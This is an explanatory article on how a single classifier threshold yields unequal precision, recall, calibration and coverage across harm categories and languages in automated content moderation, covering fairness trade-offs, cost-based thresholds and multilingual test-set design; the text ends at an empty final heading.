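# Why the same classifier threshold means different things across harm categories and languages

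## Scores, thresholds and the errors they produce

Automated content moderation uses software to judge whether a text breaks a set of rules and to act on that judgement. Social platforms apply it to posts and comments, and companies that run chatbots apply it to users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Usually, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) gives each text a numerical score for each kind of harm the rules cover, and the system acts when a score reaches a cut-off, or threshold. Operators often use the same threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8, across harm categories like hate and self-harm and across languages like Swahili and English.

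### From text to action

Suppose someone comments under a news video, "Keep talking and I'll find out where you live." The platform's classifier gives the comment a harm score between 0 and 1 for each harm category, perhaps 0.75 for threats and 0.02 for hate. If the platform deletes comments that score 0.9 or more, queues those between 0.7 and 0.9 for a human moderator, and leaves the rest up, this comment goes into the queue. A platform with the same classifier but a review threshold of 0.8 would leave it up.

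Large platforms separate prediction from action in this way. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to reviewers. An operator can therefore change a threshold without changing the model. Meta raised thresholds in early 2025, after estimating that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. This was one of the remedies listed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

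Developers without their own classifier can call a moderation endpoint, a web service that scores the text they send. OpenAI's is free and returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes/no flag and a score. OpenAI calls the score the model's "confidence" and tells developers to treat it as a signal for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision.

Guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful, give a score by a less direct route. In the method that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) sets out, the model's first word must be "safe" or "unsafe", and the software reads the raw values $z$ that the model assigns to those two words before it picks one:

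$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The system flags the text when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at or above the threshold.

All of these systems can trigger an action from a harm score. A confidence gate instead checks only the probability of the classifier's top answer from a fixed list. If that probability reaches the threshold, the software acts on the answer, whatever it is; otherwise a person decides. With a threshold of 0.9 and the options "threat" and "no threat", the news-video comment goes to a person because its top answer, "threat", has a probability of only 0.75. A comment with a threat score of 0.02 passes the gate because its top answer, "no threat", has a probability of 0.98.

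Gates have become easy to build with "typed decision interfaces", services that return one probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. TypeSafe AI offered the first, Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have followed. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies these services. In one of its examples, a user asks a voice assistant for the time, and OpenAI's model has to choose among 59 possible intents. The model chose correctly in English (with a probability of 0.98), Swahili (0.52) and Javanese (0.30), but a gate at 0.9 handled only the English request and deferred the other two. This task is intent recognition, not harm detection, but some of the best recent evidence on gates comes from tasks of this kind.

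An uneven threshold affects people differently depending on whether it applies to the harm score or to the classifier's confidence. If a classifier gives threats in Javanese lower scores than the same threats in English, a harm-score threshold lets more of the Javanese ones through. If the classifier is only less confident in Javanese, a confidence gate sends more Javanese texts to reviewers, which is slower and more expensive but not necessarily less accurate.

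### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose the threat classifier scores 10,000 comments, and human reviewers have read them carefully and determined which are threats. The counts in this example are invented, and the classifier gives only four different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Harm score | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 89 | 119 |
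| 0.30 | 12 | 801 | 813 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 9,000 | 9,008 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all texts that are truly harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system flags the 179 comments in the top two rows. *Recall* is the share of harmful texts that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%.

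Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only the top row. Precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate drops to 0.1%, but recall falls to 50%, which is the usual tradeoff when an operator moves a threshold.

### The same threshold on a different stream

Precision can also change when nobody moves anything. Take the same classifier and the same threshold of 0.7 to a stream where 10% of comments are threats, perhaps the replies to a politician in a bad week. Among 10,000 comments there are now 1,000 threats, of which the system flags 800, and 9,000 harmless comments, of which it flags 90. Precision is 800 out of 890, about 90%. Recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 1%. With $\pi$ for prevalence, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate,

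$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

so rarer harm means lower precision whenever $r$ and $f$ stay put.

Real prevalence is often far below 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Research test sets sit at the other extreme. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested moderation models on items that were about half harmful and half harmless, so that a model could not look good by flagging everything. The formula gives the invented classifier these results:

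| Prevalence | Precision at 80% recall and 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.075% (near Facebook's figure for nudity) | 6% |
| 0.205% (near its figure for graphic violence) | 14% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 99% |

A 1% false positive rate sounds strict, and on a large platform it would be hopeless. Meta reports that its enforcement on Facebook averages around 91% precision. For a classifier working alone on a category with 0.2% prevalence to match that at 80% recall, it could flag only about one harmless post in 6,300. (Meta's figure covers its enforcement as a whole, including human review, so this is no estimate of how its classifiers perform.)

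### What a score of 0.75 means

A score is *calibrated* when it matches the frequency of harm, so that 75% of the texts scored 0.75 are harmful. The invented classifier is badly calibrated for the first stream, where 30 of the 119 comments with that score, or 25%, are threats. In the stream with 10% prevalence, the same row would hold 300 threats and about 81 harmless comments, so 79% would be threats and the score would be nearly right. Calibration depends on both the classifier and the stream of texts, so a vendor can honestly calibrate a score on one mixture and still mislead customers whose mixture is different.

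Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found a gap of this size in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*. They used Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier (now closing) from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 British election. They then drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores and had five trained annotators label each one. A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of about 0.2. The scores ranked tweets usefully, but a score twice as high did not mean that toxicity was twice as likely. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the number of toxic tweets counted for one candidate from two to ten.

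The standard summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts texts into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between stated confidence and observed accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For a harm score, $\text{conf}(b)$ is the average score in the bin and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of its texts that are harmful. With each row of the first table as a bin, ECE is 4.7%. This looks low for a classifier whose score of 0.75 is 50 points away from the actual share of harmful texts. ECE weights each bin by its number of texts, and 98% of the comments are in the two bottom rows, far from the threshold, so the 119 comments just above it have little effect. A low ECE does not guarantee good decisions on balanced data either. In Hu's tests, the model with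 the lowest ECE of the five ranked, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of harmful items. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless ones. Both were tested on the same items with the same rule, in effect a threshold of 0.5.

Some classifier scores are not meant to be probabilities. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a guard model that rates risk from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, with suggested cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* grade content as safe, low, medium or high. A comment that is clearly a mild insult should get a low severity grade but a high probability of being an insult, so a threshold chosen for one kind of score is meaningless for the other.

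Other scores look like probabilities but rarely fall between zero and one, so moving the threshold changes few decisions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports on a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The verdict is almost settled by the time the model finishes reasoning, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, the model's recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

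### Ranking without a threshold

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. For the invented classifier it is 0.95. Changing the prevalence does not affect it, nor does rescaling the scores in a way that keeps the texts in the same order.

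That makes AUROC a good measure of whether a classifier separates harmful text from harmless text, but a poor guide to setting a shared threshold. Suppose the classifier gave every Javanese text half the score of its English counterpart. AUROC would be 0.95 in both languages, but a threshold of 0.7 would catch 80% of the English threats and none of the Javanese ones, because the highest Javanese score would be 0.475.

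In real tests, a model's ranking can improve while its decisions at a fixed threshold get worse. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave a model called Laya five similar past decisions before it judged posts from the social network Bluesky. AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.658 to 0.723, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Good ranking also doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers, yet their confidence estimates are less reliable than those of the paper's own model.

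### Measures for a confidence gate

A gate can be measured by its *coverage*, the share of cases it handles without a person, and its *selective error*, the error rate among those cases. On the first table, a gate set at 0.9 handles the top row, where the answer is "threat" at 0.95, and the bottom row, where the answer is "no threat" at 0.98. These rows contain 9,068 comments, so coverage is 91%. Ten harmless comments in the top row and eight threats in the bottom row get the wrong answer, so selective error is 18 in 9,068, or 0.2%. The other 932 comments go to people, although the classifier's top answer was right for 831 of them.

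Yao and colleagues give an identity for that last quantity:

$$P(\text{correct and deferred}) = \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective error})$$

In Mazzoni and Failla's results on real moderation data from Bluesky, Jev, which was also given past decisions, was right on 86.7% of posts overall. A gate at 0.8 on the confidence value that Jev returns alongside its probabilities handled 71.9% of posts at 94.3% accuracy, a selective error of 5.7%. Posts that the gate handled correctly therefore made up 67.8% of the total, so the gate would have sent the remaining correctly classified posts, about 19% of all posts, to a person.

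When harm is rare, selective error can be low even if a classifier misses every harmful comment, because it combines false positives and false negatives in a single rate. If 100 of 10,000 comments were threats, a classifier that labeled them all "no threat" with complete confidence would have 100% coverage, 1% selective error and zero recall.

### The question in exact form

Let $s$ be the harm score of a text, $t$ the threshold, and $g$ a group of texts: one harm category in one language, say, or one dialect. For each group,

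$$\text{recall}_g(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmful}, g), \qquad \text{FPR}_g(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}, g),$$

$$\text{precision}_g(t) = P(\text{harmful} \mid s \ge t, g),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. For a confidence gate at $t$, the corresponding quantities are the coverage and the selective error within each group. Fix one value of $t$ for every group. Do these rates come out close to one another, and if they do not, which of them differ, and by how much?

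## Deciding what should be equal

An operator who wants a threshold to mean the same thing in French and Portuguese, or for threats and insults, has to decide which rates should match. The operator can choose from at least six rates, and each choice protects different people.

| Equal across groups | In plain terms | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A flag is equally likely to be right | Authors of flagged texts, and the reviewers who check the flags |
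| Recall | A harmful text is equally likely to draw a flag | The people whom harmful texts target |
| False positive rate | A harmless text is equally likely to draw a flag | Authors of harmless texts |
| Harm probability at the margin | The least certain text that the system flags is equally likely to be harmful | Individual authors and targets, who get the same action on the same evidence |
| Coverage | A confidence gate handles the same share of cases without a person | People who wait for review, and reviewers with long queues |
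| Expected cost | Errors do the same average damage per text | Whoever bears the damage |

Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrongful flags. Someone whose comment was removed cares about precision, which measures how often removals are correct, while someone about to post a harmless comment cares about the false positive rate, which measures how likely it is to be removed. Neither rate measures how many threats are missed, which matters to the people being threatened. Meta could miss any number of threats on Facebook and still have the 91% precision it reports.

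*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the two failures separately. Fairness papers count the dialect speakers whom systems wrongly silence, and robustness papers count the attacks that get through in languages with little training data. The paper traces both failures to systems that judge harm by wording, and argues that anyone who fixes one should measure the effect on the other. For example, an operator who lowers the threshold for Javanese protects more targets but also silences more harmless authors.

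Choosing a single error rate still leaves open whether to fix it across all languages pooled or within each language. A system can keep its false positive rate at 1% over the pooled languages and exceed 1% in several of them. For this reason, *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a study of hidden statistical marks in AI-written text, sets thresholds both ways.

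For a confidence gate, the main conflict is between equal error and equal coverage. Yao and colleagues looked for a threshold in each language that would keep selective error within 5%. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and is not a harm task, only three languages had such a threshold on the tuning sample, and all three missed the target on new items. In the other languages, an operator who insisted on 5% would have to send every case to a person. This would control the errors, but people writing in those languages would always have to wait for human review.

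### What different prevalence rules out

The conflict between these aims became widely known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they had to go together. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

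$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

where $p$ is prevalence and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. If precision is the same in two groups and prevalence is not, then the false positive rate, recall or both must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal recall, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times as high.

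Prevalence varies much more than this between languages. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label random samples of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all from the same 24 hours in September 2022. Hate made up 0.60% of the tweets in French, 0.50% in Turkish, 0.19% in English and 0.11% in Portuguese. (The Portuguese figure is rough, since it rests on 32 hateful tweets.)

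Suppose a classifier reached 80% precision and 50% recall in French. By the identity, its false positive rate would be 0.075%. An operator could then try to make any two of the three rates match in Portuguese:

| What the operator equalizes | What then differs | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and recall (50%) | False positive rate | 0.075% | 0.014% |
| Recall (50%) and false positive rate (0.075%) | Precision | 80% | 42% |
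| Precision (80%) and false positive rate (0.014%) | Recall | 9% | 50% |

In the first row, the system is 5.5 times as likely to flag a harmless French tweet as a harmless Portuguese one. In the second, most of the Portuguese tweets it flags are harmless. In the third, it misses 91% of hateful French tweets.

Harm categories can differ even more in prevalence, which creates the same conflict. Across the eight languages, violent hate averaged 0.025% of tweets, while hate of all kinds averaged 0.29%.

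Real classifiers do much worse than the one in this example. Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Catching about half of hateful tweets would mean flagging the 3.2% of all tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, and roughly 95% of those flags would be wrong.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that applies to the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Applied to moderation, its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that harmful texts have the same average score in every group, and that harmless texts do too. All three can hold together only if prevalence is equal across groups or prediction is perfect.

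The reason is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence. If harmful texts score $x$ on average and harmless ones $y$, then

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x).$$

Two groups with different $p$ can have the same $x$ and $y$ only when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so every harmful text scores 1 and every harmless text scores 0.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Groups that almost satisfy the three conditions must have almost equal prevalence or almost perfect prediction. But Kleinberg and colleagues measure closeness by differences, which is a weak test when harm is rare. French and Portuguese differ in prevalence by only half a percentage point, so they count as close to equal, and their average scores can be close too. But precision depends on the ratio of the prevalences, which is 5.5. Similarly, an auditor who compares false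 positive rates in percentage points would see 0.075% and 0.014% as practically the same, although a difference of that size can determine whether most flags in a review queue are correct.

For rare harms, an unequal false positive rate is easier to defend than the alternatives. If a classifier reaches the same precision and recall in French and Portuguese, it flags about 755 of every million harmless tweets in French and 138 in Portuguese. The risk to any one author is small in both languages.

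### The marginal text and the average text

Calibrating the scores does not remove the conflict. Suppose two languages have perfectly calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.7. If all the flagged texts score 0.95 in one language and 0.75 in the other, precision is 95% in the first and 75% in the second. The threshold sets the lowest harm probability on which the system acts, whereas precision is the average harm probability of all the texts it flags. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can have unequal precision for this reason, as do Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

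Authors in both languages face the same standard, since every flagged text had at least a 70% chance of being harmful. Precision differs because the mix of texts differs. Perhaps abuse in the first language is mostly blatant, while in the second it is mostly sarcasm. To lower precision in the first language to 75%, the operator would have to flag another 44 texts with a score of 0.3 for every 100 it flags now, and most of those 44 would be harmless. To raise precision in the second language to 95%, it would have to stop flagging texts in that language.

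Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because rates such as precision and recall describe texts far from the margin where the decision changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) base their case against equal error rates on this problem in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within an additive margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality. This makes sense because a nearly perfect classifier gives almost all flagged texts a score near 1 in every group.

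Equality at the margin also has a weakness, because a very crude classifier can satisfy it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that predicts default from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated for black and white applicants even though the bank rejects reliable borrowers who live in neighborhoods with high default rates.

Something similar could happen in moderation without anyone intending it. Suppose a classifier is so poor at Javanese that it gives every comment with a certain swear word a score of 0.4, and 40% of those comments are abusive. The score is calibrated, but a threshold of 0.7 leaves all of the abuse up, and a threshold of 0.3 takes down all of the friendly swearing too. In English, a classifier that could use context might score the abusive comments near 0.9 and the friendly ones near 0.05. Javanese speakers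 would then get much worse moderation than English speakers, even with the same threshold and calibrated scores in both languages.

### The cost of each kind of error

The best argument for a single threshold on calibrated scores comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard derivation. Let $q$ be the probability that a text is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of acting on a harmless text, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. On average, acting costs $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$ and doing nothing costs $q\,C_{FN}$. Acting is at least as cheap when

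$$(1-q)\,C_{FP} \le q\,C_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

This rule doesn't depend on language or prevalence (a calibrated score already takes prevalence into account). If a wrongful removal hurts a French author as much as a Portuguese one, and a missed threat does as much damage in both languages, the same threshold is best for both, however much their precision and recall differ. With different thresholds, the operator would remove some texts in one language while leaving up texts in the other that are equally likely to be threats.

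The same rule is also why harm categories need different thresholds. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a comment, the threshold for threats is $1/(1+9)$, or 0.1. If wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as missing a mild insult, the threshold for mild insults is $4/(4+1)$, or 0.8. A comment with a 75% chance of being a threat should then come down, while one with a 75% chance of being a mild insult should stay up. A platform that sets 0.7 for everything is acting as if a wrongful removal were 2.3 times as bad as a miss in every category, including threats.

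Meta made a similar distinction when it changed its moderation in 2025. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organization, Meta restricted automated flagging to the most severe violations and left lesser ones for users to report.

Most platforms can also send a text to a human reviewer, which has its own loss $R$. If reviewers are always right, expected loss is lowest when the platform leaves a text up if $q$ is below $R/C_{FN}$, removes it if $q$ is above $1 - R/C_{FP}$, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrongful removal, 0.1 for a review, 9 for a missed threat and 0.25 for a missed insult. Review then starts at about 0.01 for threats and 0.4 for insults. Automatic removal starts at 0.9 for both, because a wrongful removal has the same loss in both categories.

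This gives an operator a reason to use different thresholds for different languages, even with perfectly calibrated scores, because reviewers are scarcer in some languages than in others. In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result. Where reviewers are scarce, the rule narrows the band between the two thresholds, so the software decides more cases alone and makes more mistakes of both kinds.

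It is hard to measure how bad each error is. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) asked social media users to rate a fictional platform's decisions on 40 English tweets. On the researchers' preferred open-ended scale, used by 68 people, missed hate scored −28.1, a wrongful flag −16.7 and waiting for human review −4.8. By these scores, users minded missed hate more than wrongful flags, although the paper's discussion concludes the opposite. With only the two errors in the formula, the threshold is $16.7/(16.7+28.1)$, or 0.37.

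But respondents also valued correct decisions, and they rated leaving a harmless post alone higher (36.3) than flagging a hateful one (18.2). The full loss from an error is the difference between its rating and that of the correct decision on the same text. This loss is 53.0 for a wrongful flag and 46.2 for missed hate, which raises the threshold to 0.53. Leaving out the value of correct decisions is the kind of mistake Elkan warns about, since losses can be measured from any baseline but it has to be the same one throughout. A sample of 68 people is too small to set policy, and the same answers put the threshold above or below one half depending on whether the values of correct decisions are included.

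How bad an error is may also depend on the audience. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, so a miss in one category could be many times worse than a miss in another. People in different countries differed significantly in which content they considered severe. A threshold based on American views of blasphemy or nudity would therefore reflect judgments that users elsewhere don't share.

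An operator who cannot put a number on how bad each kind of error is can limit how often each occurs instead. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) sets a stricter limit on the share of hate that the system lets through than on the share of harmless posts that it flags, then picks the pair of thresholds that sends the fewest posts to reviewers. The limits still reflect a judgment about which error is worse, but they are easier to discuss than a number for how bad each error is.

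Minimizing the expected damage from errors is also different from equalizing it. Even with the best threshold, a language with more hate or a weaker classifier will usually suffer more damage per text, and the remedy may be a different model. Hu compared moderation models by expected damage and found that the best one depended on the assumptions. OLMo-2-7B was best when at most 5% of texts were harmful, Gemma-2-9B only when harm was both common and damaging to miss, and Qwen2.5-32B in most other conditions.

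### Different cut-offs for different groups

Hardt and colleagues argue for setting a separate threshold for each group so that error rates match. Their main criterion, *equalized odds*, requires every group to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. If no set of thresholds makes both rates match, the operator uses two thresholds in a group and decides at random for the cases between them. A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires only that people who deserve the good outcome get it at the same rate in every group.

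"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a hypothetical lender who profits when at least 82% of borrowers repay. A single threshold for all races earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal opportunity earned 92.8%, and requiring equalized odds earned 80.2%.

Hardt and colleagues consider that expense partly desirable. With a single threshold, a small group whose behavior the score predicts badly bears the consequences, and the lender has little reason to improve the score. Equal opportunity moves what they call the "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, who can reduce it. A platform with a poor Javanese classifier is in much the same position, and requiring equal recall would give it a reason to buy better training data.

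The argument is weaker for content moderation, however. A lender that relaxes its cut-off for a badly predicted group pays for the extra defaults itself. But when a platform lowers its Javanese threshold to match English recall, the burden falls on Javanese authors, because the platform removes more of their harmless comments. The burden shifts to the platform only if the extra flags go to reviewers it employs. Full equalized odds creates a different problem by holding every group to the accuracy of the worst-predicted one. The platform would have to leave up some English threats it could have caught, or remove harmless English comments it could have spared.

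Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that matching error rates can leave every group worse off. They use COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, and suppose society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% the right cut-off for detention. Equal false positive rates for black and white defendants would then require a cut-off of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. A judge would detain someone from the first group with a 20% risk and release someone from the second with a 30% risk.

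They also show that making a risk score less accurate can equalize false positive rates. When they blurred the risk scores of black defendants until AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance, the false positive rates became equal. A platform could likewise pass an audit of false positive rates by using a classifier that hardly works in one of its languages.

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose instead to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then apply one cut-off to the estimates. For example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so treating equal scores equally was unfair to women. In moderation, a Javanese score of 0.5 might similarly mean the same as an English score of 0.7. They would not object to separate cut-offs on those raw scores, because doing so would apply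 one standard to both languages.

Once scores mean the same thing in every language, the remaining disagreement is whether operators should still set different cut-offs to equalize recall or false positives. Under the cost rule, they should not if the costs are the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that separate cut-offs could be justified if costs differ between groups, if there aren't enough resources to take the best action for everyone, or if one decision affects people beyond the case at hand. All three are plausible in moderation, where a missed call for violence can do more damage in a country close to civil conflict, and many languages have too few reviewers. An operator with such a reason can include it in the costs and defend it there, which is better than choosing a rate to equalize and accepting whatever costs that implies.

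To show the limits of their criterion, Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which the scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same statistics, but in one the score seems to profile people by group and in the other it uses a relevant fact such as income. No test based on those statistics can tell the situations apart, so the researchers recommend treating a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

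Both sides also depend on correct labels. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. Arrest records, for instance, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. In moderation, annotators supply the labels. If they mistake a dialect for abuse, a classifier can be perfectly calibrated to their mistakes, and every rate in this section will measure agreement with the annotators.

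## Building test sets that can be compared

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the threats in an English test set and 60% of those in a Javanese one. The classifier may be worse at Javanese, in which case a lower threshold might help. But the Javanese threats may also be subtler, the Javanese annotators may count more remarks as threats, or the sets may be too small for the difference to be meaningful. In those cases, an operator who lowers the threshold removes more harmless Javanese comments because of a flaw in the test.

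### Translated and native texts

The simplest way to make two test sets equally hard is to put the same texts in both. These parallel items hold content fixed, but someone has to translate them, and a threat translated from English is still one that an English speaker thought of. Native texts contain the slang, spelling and targets that a classifier will encounter in use, but their difficulty varies. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of tweets from a single day in September 2022, found that political hate made up 66% of all hate in the German sample and did not occur in the Arabic sample. A difference in a classifier's recall between those two samples could come from the language or from the kind of hate.

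Results on parallel items also depend on whether a person or a large language model (LLM) translated them. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each option, mainly to see whether English thresholds work in 13 other languages. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on human translations, but only 0.6 points lower on the team's LLM translations. Because the two kinds of translation covered different tasks and languages, the team also ran a paired test on two benchmarks, Belebele (which tests reading comprehension) and XNLI. Every model answered the same 100 items per benchmark in English, in the benchmark's own human translation and in an LLM translation.

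| Accuracy, average of 25 models | English | LLM translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |
| Belebele, Tamil only | 98.8% | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese only | 91.2% | 86.2% | 76.8% |

The models did better on the LLM translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Using only LLM translations would have hidden about three quarters of the Belebele gap and more than half of the XNLI gap. Overconfidence was also lower, falling from 8.2 to 2.4 points on Vietnamese XNLI, so a threshold would have looked safer than it was. Du and colleagues think LLM translations are easier for these models because they stay close to the English wording.

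A human translator can also blur the detail that determines the right answer, though, and a model then fails for a reason that would not arise in a text by a native writer. The paired test cannot distinguish such a failure from a real weakness of the model in that language. It also used one LLM translator and two tasks unrelated to harm.

The evidence on harm detection is suggestive but less controlled. PolyGuardPrompts, a set of prompts and chatbot answers from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), covers eight of the 13 languages, and Du and colleagues used an LLM to translate it into the other five. In the original eight, which include French and German, accuracy was 4.4 to 7.5 points lower than in English. In the other five, it was only 0.9 to 1.9 points lower in Swahili, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Malay, but 6.8 points lower in Tamil. Taken at face value, these figures mean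 that the models moderate Swahili better than French, which is hard to believe because they lost 37 points in Swahili on human translations of toxic prompts. Kumar and colleagues had also used an LLM, GPT-4o, but had it criticize and revise each of its translations. LLM-translated texts can therefore differ considerably in difficulty, so a test set should at least use the same translation method for all its languages.

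One compromise is to adapt texts instead of translating them literally. In *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025), professional translators adapted about 1,000 English prompts from Reddit, replacing American references with local ones where possible. The team then added 50 to 100 new prompts per language that contained no profanity, were hard to translate into English and concerned the local culture. One Thai prompt is a question about the role of a monarch, which could lead a chatbot to insult the royal family. A list of known toxic words matched about 24% of the toxic prompts overall, and its match rate was about eight percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the adapted ones. An operator can compare languages on the adapted prompts and use the new ones to look for harms that no translation from English would contain.

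### Harmless texts that look harmful

A classifier can have a false positive rate of zero if the harmless half of the test set consists of recipes and football scores. A useful test set needs *hard negatives*, which are harmless texts that share words or topics with harmful ones. The hardest are made by changing a harmful text just enough to make it harmless. For example, replacing "live" with "stand" in "Keep talking and I'll find out where you live" removes the threat.

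*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model by Astroware AI, traces the method to two papers from 2020 on general language tasks. In one of them, Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on original texts failed on versions with small edits that reversed the correct label. Paul Röttger and colleagues established this kind of testing for hate speech in 2021 with HateCheck, a set of short texts that each test a known difficulty. HateCheck pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that resemble them.

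Real streams also contain hard negatives, and languages differ in how many. In HateDay, insults and swearing that were not hateful outnumbered hateful tweets by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Suppose a classifier flags half of the hateful tweets and 10% of the merely offensive ones in both languages, and makes no other mistakes. Its precision would be 67% in French and 21% in Portuguese. Two test sets with equal numbers of insults would not show this difference. Such false positives are common. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues also found high scores for tweets that only mentioned hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman.

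The false positive rate on hard negatives means little without the recall on their harmful counterparts. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to write requests that break a rule and then edit them slightly so that they no longer do. A guard model called PolyGuard-Qwen flagged 67% of the harmful requests and 22% of the harmless ones. On a second set, which disguised the harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, it flagged 21% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so the lower false positive rate does not by itself show an improvement.

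### Where annotators draw the line

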